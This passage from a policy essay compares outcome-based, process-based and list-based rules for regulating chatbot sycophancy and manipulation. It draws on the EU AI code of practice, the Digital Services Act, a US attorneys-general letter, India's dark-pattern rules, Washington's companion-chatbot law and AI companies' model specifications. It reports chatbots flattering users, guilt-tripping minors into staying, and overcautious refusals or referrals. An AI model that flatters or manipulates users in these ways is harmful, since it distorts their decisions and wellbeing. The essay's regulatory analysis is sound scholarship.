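Thresholds are a separate problem, and the likelihood standard helps less with them because a likely harm can still be too small to count. The people in the live-chat study became less willing to apologize, which is a real loss for them and their friends, but no regulator would call one unresolved quarrel significant harm. A regulator could try adding up the quarrels across millions of users, but the Commission's guidelines only partly support this. They list scale and cumulative effects among the factors that make harm significant, but they also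 require the effect on individuals to be material and significant in each case. Ordinary sycophancy, which does a little damage to many people, may well fall below that threshold. A legislature that wants to cover it could lower the threshold, as EU consumer law does, but the rule would then also cover a lot of ordinary advertising and bad advice.

Outcome-based rules also tend to work late. By the time someone sues over a death, the company may be unable to pay. Character.AI, whose companion chatbots are at the center of lawsuits over teenagers' suicides, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects the company's technology to survive under license anyway. But both Article 5(1)(a) and the FTC's unfairness test allow an agency to act on likely harm without waiting for a victim, and the duty of care that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes would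 require companies to evaluate products for risks to minors.

When an agency acts before anyone has come to harm, the most accessible evidence is what the company knew and did. The Commission's well-being chatbot breaks the law if it can distort users' behavior in a significantly harmful way and its provider has not taken appropriate measures to prevent this. An official applying that rule would spend much of the time asking what the provider tested, what it found and what it changed before release.

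## The case for requiring a process

A legislature can require a company to be ready to tell officials what it tested and what it changed. Under a process-based rule, a company must define what it means by sycophancy or manipulation, test its model for that behavior, record the results and justify releasing the model. Lawmakers can pass such a rule before there is an agreed definition, because each company has to supply its own.

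Companies are better placed than officials to do this. They hold the conversation logs, know what their training rewarded, and can compare two versions of a model on real users. In the heart-medicine example, the companion chatbot's maker could have checked before release how the model responds to someone who wants to stop taking a drug. An agency that hears about the illness a year later has to reconstruct this information from outside the company.

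An agency can also use a written definition against the company that wrote it. Suppose a company's plan says that its chatbot should not praise work it has not seen, and allows this in at most 1 percent of test conversations. If the company's records show a rate of 12 percent and it released the model anyway, the agency can use them to prove that the company broke its own plan. The company could hardly argue that it didn't understand a standard it wrote itself.

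### Management-based regulation

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003), the standard account of such rules, classifies rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the government intervenes. A technology-based rule prescribes equipment or methods. A performance-based rule, like an outcome-based rule, sets a result the firm must achieve or avoid. A management-based rule, which other scholars call process-based, requires the firm to plan how it will serve a public goal but lets it choose the methods.

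Which type is likely to work depends on how easily officials can measure results and how much firms differ from one another and change over time.

| | Firms are alike and change slowly | Firms differ or change quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Officials can measure results cheaply | Performance-based or technology-based | Performance-based |
| Officials cannot measure results cheaply | Technology-based | Management-based |

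Chatbots seem to belong in the bottom right cell because researchers disagree about how to measure sycophancy, and companies build their models differently and replace them often. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, apply the theory to AI for much the same reasons. They add that AI has so many uses that no regulator could write fixed standards for all of them.

Coglianese and Lazer assume that the government broadly understands its goal and only has trouble measuring progress toward it. Their main example is food safety. American meat inspectors traditionally looked at and smelled carcasses, which doesn't detect microbes. In the late 1990s, regulators began requiring meat and poultry plants to list the hazards at each stage of production, find the points where they could control them, set their own limit for each point, monitor it, correct any breach and keep records.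 Everyone agreed on what *Salmonella* was, but sycophancy has no agreed definition, so an official can read every word of a chatbot conversation and still not know whether it was sycophantic.

Coglianese and Crum extend the theory to this harder case. They argue that management-based rules can make AI firms "define more clearly what is ill-defined", and that such rules may often be the only practical option. Their argument is plausible, but the successes they cite are reductions in toxic air pollution and foodborne illness, where regulators already knew what they wanted to reduce.

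### When companies will not do it voluntarily

Coglianese and Lazer also model when a firm will plan and act without legal pressure. The firm compares the cost of planning with E(M), the payoff it expects from carrying out the resulting plan. If planning has a 10 percent chance of revealing a way to save $1 million, and otherwise reveals nothing useful, E(M) is $100,000. The firm will plan only if planning costs less than that.

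Requiring firms to plan is sometimes enough, because they then find improvements they want to make. Massachusetts required heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan reductions but not to carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80 percent of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified.

Firms have less reason to look for problems if they must fix what they find. Suppose planning also has a 10 percent chance of uncovering a problem that the regulator makes the firm spend $2 million to fix. E(M) falls to minus $100,000, so the firm is better off not looking. A law that requires firms to fix problems therefore also has to require them to look.

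A rule on sycophancy probably needs both requirements. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated sycophantic replies as better, so a company that reduces flattery may lose customers to one that does not. If the law required only testing, the company could file the results and change nothing.

### The EU code of practice on harmful manipulation

*Regulatory Markets*, a paper on AI governance, classifies almost all AI regulation in the West so far as management-based. A detailed example that covers manipulation is the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, and it gives makers of the most advanced models one way to meet their duties under the AI Act. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that those duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

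The code defines harmful manipulation as the risk that a model will help cause a "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The targets are large groups or individuals who make high-stakes decisions, and the means can be persuasion, deception or personalized targeting. The ban in Article 5(1)(a) of the same Act can apply even when only one person is harmed. Telling one student that a draft is ready would probably not count as harmful manipulation under the code. A company might still have to examine sycophancy under a separate duty to look for other large-scale risks, such as those to public mental health.

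The first step is to identify the risk. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, companies that sign the code must always assess manipulation, along with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and cyberattacks. Each company then writes scenarios for how its model might cause harmful manipulation, such as a political campaign that uses the model to talk to millions of voters. The company decides how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them.

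Next, the company analyzes the risk by gathering existing evidence, testing the model, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. The tests must be at least "state of the art", other researchers must be able to reproduce them, and their results must reasonably indicate how the model behaves outside the test. The company chooses its methods, though the code suggests some, such as question sets, simulations and studies with human participants. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the company searched early and found nobody qualified.

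The company then decides how much risk is acceptable. For manipulation, it must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its model has not reached, and leave a safety margin. It must base the tiers on the model's capabilities and may also consider its propensities, meaning what it tends to do. Basing tiers on capabilities works better for hacking than for flattery. A model that cannot hack cannot attack a power grid, but practically any chatbot can flatter, so what matters is how often it does.

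If the risk is too high, the company must reduce it before going ahead. It can filter the training data, retrain the model to refuse certain requests, monitor its output or restrict who can use it. It then repeats the assessment and may release the model only once it judges every identified risk acceptable.

Finally, the company reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what would undermine that reasoning. It includes the test results and scoring methods, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials can read some of the material behind each score. Companies must generally update reports on their most capable models every six months. If a company learns that its model has led to serious harm to someone's mental health, it normally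 has 15 days to file an initial report.

The European Commission supplies the name of the risk, a short definition and some standards of scientific quality. The company chooses the scenarios, tests, scoring and tiers. Even the quality standards depend partly on the industry, because the code defines "best practice" as what the providers of these models accept as best. It defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research that goes beyond best practice, which gives outside researchers some influence over what companies must do.

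### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act imposes similar duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year they must assess the risks their services pose to elections, minors and users' mental well-being, among other things, and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. They must also pay for an independent audit and publish the assessment and the audit report, though they may remove confidential material. The maximum fine is 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover. The act covers a chatbot only if the chatbot or one of its features, such as web search, qualifies as a platform or search engine.

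The Act requires more openness than the code of practice, under which companies publish summaries of their reports only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Adam's Law, one of the American chatbot statutes of 2026, also requires assessments and audits.

### The attorneys general's letter

American state officials have asked companies to adopt a similar process without waiting for new laws. On December 9, 2025, a group of Attorneys General (2025) wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Character Technologies, about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. Pennsylvania led the effort with New Jersey, West Virginia and Massachusetts, according to its Attorney General's announcement, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025). The letter linked chatbots to several deaths, including the suicides of a 14-year-old and a 16-year-old.

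In footnotes, the attorneys general define a sycophantic model as one that "single-mindedly pursues human approval", for example by flattering users too much, validating doubts, fueling anger or urging impulsive actions. Read literally, this definition would not cover a model that flatters people often but not single-mindedly. They define a "delusional output" as one that is false or likely to mislead the user, including those in which the chatbot presents itself as human-like. By this definition, a chatbot that gives the wrong train time has produced a delusional output. The attorneys general also call both kinds of output dark patterns, which merges terms that researchers usually keep separate.

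These definitions would cause serious trouble in a prohibition, but they matter less in a request for better procedures. Most of the 16 changes that the attorneys general asked for would make sense under any of the rival definitions of sycophancy. They asked companies to:

- write policies on these outputs, and train the people whose ratings shape the models to follow them
- test models before release and publish the results
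- name the executives responsible, and keep decisions about safety separate from revenue goals
- submit to independent audits that regulators can review
- let outside researchers test models before release and publish without the company's approval
- keep a public log of incidents and what the company did about them

Two other requests need a more precise definition. The first is that companies recall a product if they cannot stem "dangerous" sycophantic or delusional outputs, and the second is that they notify users who were exposed to potentially harmful ones. Cheng and colleagues' validation scorer flagged most model replies to requests for advice, so a company that used it might have to notify almost everyone who had asked for advice.

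The Attorneys General wanted commitments by January 16, 2026. They warned that companies without adequate safeguards might be violating existing state laws, such as those on unfair practices, defective products and children's privacy, though their letter created no new duties. In *Tech Companies Should Curb ‘Sycophantic and Delusional’ AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say*, Friedman (2025) reported that OpenAI was reviewing the letter and shared the concerns. Microsoft declined to comment, and Google and Character Technologies had not replied. The companies do not appear to have published any fuller answers they sent by the deadline.

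### Easy definitions and paper audits

A company that writes its own definition can choose one that is easy to meet. It might test only whether its model agrees with incorrect arithmetic, pass, and keep selling a chatbot that sides with every user who describes a quarrel. Coglianese and Lazer describe the same temptation in the food industry, where a firm gains little by listing a hazard that inspectors would otherwise miss, especially if it is expensive to fix. When the US Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations at 44, of which 42 had incomplete hazard analyses.

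Inspectors may also end up checking only documents. The US Food and Drug Administration visited fish processors once a year and usually examined one product line. About half the time that line wasn't running, so the inspectors could only review the paperwork. Private auditors, whom New York City relies on to check hiring algorithms, have a further reason to be lenient if the company they audit pays them. An auditor can confirm that a company ran its sycophancy test and recorded the score, but without an outside standard has little basis for saying it was the wrong test.

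Two companies can also follow the process faithfully and reach incompatible results. Suppose one defines manipulation as hidden influence and tests whether users can tell what the chatbot is trying to get them to do, while another measures how much its chatbot changes people's opinions. A companion app that openly guilt-trips its users would pass the first test, and a chatbot that persuades people with accurate facts might fail the second. Users' protection would depend on which company they chose, and an official would have no common scale for comparing the two.

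### Publication, access and comparison

Defenders of process-based rules can reply that an easy definition is harder to defend once other people can read it. If a company has to publish its test questions and scoring method, a journalist or competitor can point out that it tested only arithmetic. This reply depends on companies actually making this material public, which the attorneys general asked for and the EU code only partly requires.

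Outside access is a stronger answer to the problem of paper audits. Anyone with an account can question a chatbot at any hour, whereas a fish inspector may arrive when the production line is idle. The European Commission's code goes further by generally requiring companies to give independent evaluators free access after release, including to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The Digital Services Act gives researchers access to some platform data, and in December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for failing to provide it. But evaluators who can only send test messages need the company's data to see how months of flattery affected a real user.

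The third reply is that definitions will improve as regulators compare them. The AI Office receives every signatory's report, so it could ask one company to run another's test. That is feasible with 5 to 15 companies, whereas the US chemical-safety rule that Coglianese and Lazer studied covers more than 25,000 facilities. Companies must also review their procedures at least once a year and keep them state of the art, so a company would struggle to defend a crude test once a rival had published a better one.

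This might work, but experience in research is not encouraging. Researchers have published their definitions of sycophancy openly, and Batzner and colleagues still found five different kinds of test. Researchers have little reason to converge, but a regulator could give companies a reason. At some point, though, the regulator would have to decide which definition is better, which the process-based rule had let it postpone. By then it would at least have several companies' test results to draw on.

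A process-based rule may have an effect even when compliance is poor. After the new food-safety rules took effect, the Department of Agriculture found 10 to 60 percent less *Salmonella*, depending on the product. Coglianese and Lazer caution that these figures do not control for other possible causes. Coglianese and Nash are more skeptical about pollution. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, they conclude that such strategies are unlikely to produce results large or reliable enough to make them the mainstay of environmental protection.

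Food regulators could test meat for *Salmonella* themselves, so they had some idea whether plants' plans were working. AI regulators have no equivalent test. If every AI company reported less sycophancy by its own measure, an official could not be sure that users were getting less flattery.

The Department of Agriculture also set its own limits for *Salmonella* and *E. coli* and enforced them alongside the plants' plans. Coglianese and Crum accept a similar combination for AI where a danger is specific enough. For example, a rule might require a chatbot to give crisis hotline details when a user asks for self-harm instructions. An inspector could check that without first defining sycophancy.

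## The case for listing forbidden examples

A rule about crisis hotlines is easy to check because it specifies one situation and one response. A rule that lists forbidden examples makes prohibitions specific in the same way, and it doesn't have to define the general concept.

The main argument for listing forbidden examples is that people who disagree about a definition often agree about particular cases. Philosophers disagree about whether an open guilt trip is manipulation, but at least three lists forbid a version of it, and their drafters did not have to decide whether manipulation must be hidden. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 forbids traders from telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk unless they buy. The *Guidelines for Prevention and Regulation of Dark Patterns, 2023* (2023), from India's Central Consumer Protection Authority, forbid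 phrases that use guilt to sell something. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) targets companion chatbots that simulate loneliness or guilt when a child wants to end a conversation.

Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin described the same pattern in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). In the 1970s, both had worked with an American commission on research ethics whose members usually agreed on which experiments were acceptable but gave different reasons. People also disagree about some cases, such as whether charm or nagging is manipulative, so a list works best for acts that almost nobody defends.

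A list also gives clear notice and is quick to enforce. An engineer can test for a named act before release, and an inspector who finds it doesn't have to show that it changed anyone's decision. For example, a rule that lists false deadlines forbids them even when they don't hurry anyone.

### India's thirteen dark patterns

India's guidelines name and illustrate 13 patterns, including "basket sneaking" (adding items to a customer's order without consent) and fake virus warnings. The draft named 10, according to Deloitte's *Tax alert* (2023).

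The guidelines forbid dark patterns in general, even though the list looks closed. They define dark patterns as deceptive designs that subvert or impair users' choice, tricking them into doing something they did not intend. The regulator can add patterns to the list, and its decision is final in any dispute about interpretation. The guidelines are less clear about whether the list is binding. One clause treats anyone who engages in a listed practice as engaging in a dark pattern, but the annex containing the list describes its contents as "only guidance". Conventus Law calls the text "somewhat contradictory" and warns that it could lead to disputes and self-censorship.

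By August 2026 the regulator had acted against nine platforms, according to IANS's *CCPA cracks down on dark patterns* (2026). It fined seven of them a total of 2 million rupees (around $20,000). The largest fine, 700,000 rupees, went to the grocery-delivery company Zepto for adding handling charges and membership fees during checkout. The regulator made the other two, the airline IndiGo and the ticket seller BookMyShow, change their screens.

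The IndiGo case shows how simple enforcement can be. Customers who declined an extra on the airline's app had to choose "No I will take risk". The guidelines list a very similar phrase, "I will stay unsecured", as an example of "confirm shaming", which they define as using fear, shame, ridicule or guilt to make a sale. IndiGo changed the wording to "No, I will not add to the trip" without anyone having to work out how many customers the old phrase had frightened into paying.

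The fines are probably too small to deter large companies, and companies may not find much when they check themselves. In November 2025, 26 e-commerce companies declared themselves free of dark patterns. Free Press Journal's *26 Leading E-Commerce Companies Self-Declare* lists Zepto and PharmEasy, an online pharmacy, among them. Both had been fined by August 2026, though the conduct may have predated their declarations.

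### The EU's blacklist and its general clauses

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive combines a list with a general clause. Its Annex I began with 31 practices that are unfair in all circumstances, including false deadlines, and later amendments added others, such as fake consumer reviews. An authority can still try to show that an unlisted practice is misleading or aggressive, or that it breaches the general clause, which forbids practices that fall short of professional diligence and distort, or are likely to distort, the average consumer's economic behavior. The list therefore gives authorities a faster way to act against familiar tricks than the general clause, which they can still use against new ones.

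Officials can check a large number of websites against a list. In January 2023 the European Commission and national authorities reported that they had searched 399 online shops for three kinds of dark pattern. They found at least one on 148 sites, including false countdown timers on 42. Lists can also support fines over very short phrases. In 2024 the Dutch consumer authority fined Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, about €1.1 million, partly for urging children to "Get it now", because Annex I forbids traders to urge children directly to buy.

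Article 25 of the Digital Services Act starts with the general ban instead. Online platforms must not design their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The European Commission may issue guidelines on specific practices, and the article suggests three: making one choice more prominent, asking again after a user has chosen, and making a service harder to leave than to join.

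The Commission enforced the ban without waiting for guidelines. In December 2025 it fined X, partly for selling the blue check mark to anyone who paid. The mark had once shown that X had verified an account. Selling it doesn't resemble any of the three suggestions, so a list limited to them would not have covered it. But the Commission took almost two years to decide the case, which it had opened in December 2023. Article 25 also excludes practices covered by the older directive or EU data-protection law, so officials have to establish which law applies before they use the article.

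### A narrow ban after a scandal

Lawmakers can also wait for an example that almost everyone condemns and ban only that. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) describes the EU's ban on "nudification" as a direct result of the scandal over Grok, the chatbot on X that people used to undress others in photographs. Fifty-seven members of the European Parliament pushed for the ban. It became part of the AI Act through an amending regulation that entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act’s Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026), and companies had until December 2 to comply.

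The ban covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activities without that person's consent. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that consent must be explicit, informed and freely given. People can still dispute some of these conditions, such as whether a stylized picture is "realistic", but an official can apply the ban without a theory of manipulation or evidence of psychological harm.

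Even this narrow ban includes a more open standard. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, the ban applies to a company that markets a system for the purpose of making such material, and to anyone who uses a system to make it. It also applies to a company that markets a system without "reasonable safety measures" to prevent this. A general image generator has many lawful uses, so its maker's liability will depend on which measures count as reasonable. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists some candidates, including filtering, training the model to refuse, and classifiers that check requests and outputs.

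This approach avoids most disputes about borderline cases, but it is reactive, since somebody has to be harmed publicly enough for lawmakers to notice. It also suits sexual deepfakes better than sycophancy, because a single deepfake can be a serious wrong, whereas the harm from sycophancy may build up over months of conversations that each look harmless.

### What the chatbot laws list

American states have legislated quickly. Gluck and Fryc (2026) followed 98 chatbot bills in 34 states in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*. In late August they listed 16 enacted laws, five of them from 2025, and marked only one, Washington's, as dealing with sycophancy. California and New York enacted clauses against flattery later in the year.

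The first chatbot laws mainly required companies to disclose that users were talking to a machine and to respond to signs of suicidal thinking. Several 2026 laws also restrict how chatbots are designed. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) lists bills in Washington, Oregon, Iowa and Georgia among those that target emotional manipulation or features that keep people talking, and notes that Oregon's addresses rewards for prolonged use. All four bills are now law.

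Washington's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its list applies when an operator knows that a user is under 18, or when the chatbot is directed at minors. The operator must take "reasonable measures" to prohibit "manipulative engagement techniques", which the law describes as techniques that cause the chatbot to engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with the user. It gives eight examples:

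- prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship
- excessive praise "designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use"
- imitating a romantic partnership
- simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave, cut back or delete the account
- promoting isolation from family and friends, or exclusive reliance on the chatbot
- encouraging the minor to withhold information from parents or other trusted adults
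- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the minor needs to return often
- soliciting gifts or purchases as necessary to maintain the relationship

An auditor could test for several of these without much theory, for example by posing as a 14-year-old, saying goodbye to the chatbot 200 times, and counting how often it pleads with the child to stay. A few pleas might not prove a breach, because the law requires reasonable measures rather than perfect results. The Washington State Legislature started with a flat prohibition and three examples, then added five more and softened the duty. A breach counts as an unfair or deceptive act under the state's consumer protection law, and Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* notes that individuals can sue.

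The item on praise, which is the closest to sycophancy, is much harder to test because it brings back both the dispute over definitions and the need to prove a purpose. Someone has to decide how much praise is excessive and whether anyone designed it to create attachment or prolong use. If a model learned to praise people from user ratings, the company could argue that nobody designed the praise for either purpose.

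Reason Foundation's *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) criticized the bill as vague and asked for "testable, and objective requirements based on concrete product features". This is a reason to make the list more specific rather than to drop it. Oregon's concern with rewards comes closer to that standard, since an inspector can see whether an app gives points for long sessions. But praise for a child's poem doesn't correspond to a feature an inspector could find in the app's settings.

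The draft rules on human-like AI services that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 include even more abstract items. They forbid harming users' mental health through "emotional manipulation" and using emotional traps to induce unreasonable decisions. They also prohibit providers from making addiction or the replacement of social contact a design goal. The list ends with a catch-all clause covering other violations of the law. A company that doesn't know what counts as emotional manipulation learns little from a list that gives "emotional manipulation" as an example. A separate requirement to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use is far easier to check.

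### Extending a list to new cases

A court can judge an unlisted case by comparing it with the listed ones. American courts often read a catch-all clause as covering only things of the same kind as those listed. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court reversed a conviction for transporting a stolen airplane across state lines. The law against transporting stolen motor vehicles listed automobiles, trucks and motorcycles, then added "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". An airplane fits those words literally, but the Court took the list to mean vehicles that move on land, and reasoned that people deserve fair warning of what a criminal law forbids. Congress later amended the law to cover aircraft.

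The same method works on the model clause, which forbids confirming a false medicine dose, praising unseen work, or "otherwise" flattering users to their detriment. In both examples, the chatbot vouches for something without good grounds. The chatbot that assured a student that a conference draft was nearly ready, against the advisor's judgment, did much the same, so the catch-all wording plausibly covers it. The clause does not cover the sympathetic reply that told a recruiter he had caused real harm. Two judges could reasonably disagree about generous praise for a mediocre poem that the chatbot has read.

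Regulators can be bolder than courts. In September 2026, India's regulator fined the operator of Rapido, a ride-hailing app, 1 million rupees, half the total of the seven earlier fines. Kapoor (2026) reports in *CCPA fines Rapido Rs 10 lakh over misleading fare prompts, dark patterns* that the app told waiting customers that drivers were not accepting the quoted fare and suggested adding 10, 20 or 30 rupees. The regulator called this confirm shaming.

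The guidelines illustrate confirm shaming with embarrassing phrases that customers must use to decline something, such as "charity is for rich, I don't care". Rapido's prompt did not embarrass anyone, but the definition also mentions fear, and a waiting customer may well fear not getting a ride. The regulator also found "interface interference", because the app showed higher fares in green and warned in red or orange when customers lowered them. The definition requires a design to highlight some information and obscure other information, and it is less obvious what Rapido's colors obscured.

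Rapido argued that the extra payment was voluntary and that its matching algorithm ignored the amount. But the app had told customers that paying more improved their chance of getting a ride. The regulator replied that Rapido had no data showing that paying more helped. The decision seems fair to customers, but a company that had read only the illustrations might not have predicted it.

A legislature can also delegate updates to an agency. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model law drafted for three advocacy groups, defines dark patterns to include "any practice the Federal Trade Commission refers to as a 'dark pattern'", as well as any interface that substantially impairs choice. A new FTC report could extend the definition without a vote in the state. This keeps the law current, but "refers to" is very broad, and FTC staff may not write every report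 with another jurisdiction's law in mind. The bill also lets a state's attorney general make rules, including the metrics companies must use to assess risks to users. Rulemaking is slower, but it gives companies a single official text to follow.

The rules differ in how they treat unlisted conduct and in who can add to the list.

| Rule | Conduct not on the list | Who can add examples |
|---|---|---|
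| India's guidelines | The general ban may cover it | The consumer regulator |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | The general clause may cover it | EU lawmakers |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | The general ban may cover it | The Commission, through guidelines |
| EU nudification ban | Lawful unless another rule forbids it | EU lawmakers |
| Washington's chatbot law | May count, because the examples follow the word "including" | The state legislature |

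### Near-variants, harmless cases and conversation

The usual objection to lists is that companies can evade them by changing a practice slightly. The EU's blacklist covers a trader who says their livelihood depends on a sale. A companion app whose character pleads that it will "disappear" unless the user renews a subscription makes much the same appeal, but a chatbot has no job or livelihood to lose, so an authority would have to treat the plea as an aggressive practice, which requires evidence of its likely effect on consumers. Washington's item on simulated loneliness applies when a child indicates a wish to leave, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that mentions its loneliness ten minutes earlier, though the law's general description of manipulative techniques might still do so.

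Lists can also forbid harmless or even helpful conduct. If a chatbot suggests that a distressed teenager come back after seeing a counselor and say how it went, it is prompting the user to return for emotional support. If it advises a child not to tell an abusive parent about a call to a helpline, it is encouraging the child to withhold information from a parent. Washington's drafting reduces this problem, because the operator only has to take reasonable measures against techniques that create or prolong an emotional relationship. Rehearsing *Romeo and Juliet* with a student is therefore probably allowed. But a cautious company may train its model to avoid anything that resembles a listed item, since that is easier than teaching it the exceptions.

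A catch-all clause helps a rule cover near-variants of the listed acts, but it also makes the rule more likely to cover harmless cases. Narrower items reduce coverage of both. Legislatures can partly avoid this tradeoff by setting stricter penalties for the listed acts than for violations of the catch-all clause, so that companies face the heaviest fines only for conduct they could clearly identify in advance.

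Lists written for screens also apply only partly to conversation. India's definition of confirm shaming covers "a phrase, video, audio or any other means", so it could apply to a chatbot's reply. But the practice must result in a purchase or a continued subscription, so the definition would not cover a free chatbot that uses guilt to keep someone talking. Rules about pale buttons and tiny fonts have no close counterpart in a chat. A chatbot can make an option less attractive by describing it briefly or mentioning it last, but ordinary advice does that too.

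*AI Chatbots* (JCOTS, 2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's technology commission, recommends that lawmakers target design features rather than content. It lists sycophancy among the features linked to emotional harm, along with human-like design, prolonged conversations and inadequate ways to end them. The distinction between design and content is clear for a session timer or an account-deletion button. Sycophancy is harder to classify because it may come from how a company trained its model, but users encounter it only in what the chatbot writes.

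Chatbot laws list kinds of speech rather than exact sentences. "Encouraging minors to withhold information from parents" covers thousands of possible replies, and each company has to decide which of its model's replies count. Every item is therefore a definition with its own borderline cases. Some items are still much easier to apply than "manipulation", and lawmakers can include those while leaving out behaviors they cannot describe as clearly.

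## How AI companies write and enforce their own rules

AI companies face the same borderline cases as lawmakers, but unlike legislatures, they can train the model itself to interpret the rule. A company can write down a principle, explain the reasons for it, add worked cases, and train its model to apply them in conversations that nobody foresaw. Supporters think this approach suits conduct that is too varied to list.

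A principle against flattery is a standard in Kaplow's sense, but the model, rather than a court, determines what the principle requires as it writes each reply. The company can then read a sample of the replies and retrain the model if it disagrees with them.

Anthropic argues for principles over rules in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It concedes that rules are more transparent and predictable, easier to evaluate, and harder for a user to talk a model out of. But rules can work badly in unforeseen situations. Anthropic's example is a rule that Claude must always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics, even in unusual cases where this is not in the person's interest. Anthropic fears that training on such a rule could teach Claude a broader habit of protecting itself at the expense of the person it is supposed to help.

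OpenAI has relied more on specific instructions. Its Model Spec is the public document that describes how its models should behave. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) argued that a model could in theory derive many answers from general principles, but that doing so on the fly was impractical and made the model less predictable. The company has since moved some way toward Anthropic's position. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which introduced the edition of October 29, 2026, argues that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

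### OpenAI's Model Spec

The October 2026 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec is the eighth since May 2024, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). OpenAI reorganized the document around five values. The model should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, support people's ability to act for themselves, and show care for everyone its work affects. Each principle still has one of five levels of authority. Nobody can override a "root" principle in a conversation, and only OpenAI can change a "system" one. Developers who build on the model can change principles at the next level. A user can override a "user" principle by explicit instruction, and context alone can override a "guideline".

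The level matters a great deal for sycophancy. In the February 2025 edition, "Don't be sycophantic" was a user-level default, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Developers as well as users can override such defaults, so the maker of a companion app could have instructed OpenAI's model to praise its users, within the limits of the higher-level rules. The section did not define sycophancy precisely. It told the model to keep the factual content of an answer the same however a user phrased the question, and to behave like "a firm sounding board" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*) when giving feedback on someone's work.

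The current edition drops most of the style instructions, including one to be warm, but keeps a default that the model should approach questions objectively. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that a user or developer can request a one-sided answer, but the model should not take sides merely because it guesses that doing so would please them. An earlier revision, in August 2026, clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

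OpenAI also tries to explain why flattery is a failure. In a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the company warns against a model that optimizes for "immediate approval" and against one that privately decides what a person "really" wants. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of that regret as the user's decision.

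In one of OpenAI's worked cases, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. OpenAI marks it as a violation to place the order without comment, which ignores the earlier request, or to flatly refuse, which gives that request too much weight. In the compliant reply, the model asks whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait a little before deciding.

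Showing two opposite mistakes is more useful than listing forbidden acts, because it also helps prevent overcorrection. But the lava cake example is easy. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new edition is that many of its new examples have answers that several reasons all support, so they don't help a model or a reader with difficult cases. A harder example would be the recruiter who had misled a candidate, where the question is how much sympathy should come before the criticism.

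The Spec has a red line on manipulation, but the red line doesn't define the term. OpenAI promises not to allow the use of its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation", or for undermining human autonomy. Mowshowitz found the red lines unchanged in October 2026. The 2025 editions also contained a separate rule on targeted political manipulation. Both the red line and that rule are mainly about what people do to others with the model, whereas the sycophancy default is about how the model treats its own user.

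### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic comes closer to defining manipulation, which its constitution describes as an attempt to influence someone's beliefs or actions through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency. Claude may influence people by sharing evidence, giving demonstrations or making sound arguments, and may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Anthropic also offers a rule of thumb that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

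These tests draw on several rival philosophical accounts. The disclosure test fits the view that manipulation is hidden influence, so the father who openly guilt-trips his daughter might pass it. He would have more trouble with the accuracy requirement if her trip would not really make her parents sick with fear. A court might find this mixture awkward because the tests can conflict, but it may be an advantage for a model, since a reply that fails any of the tests should be reconsidered.

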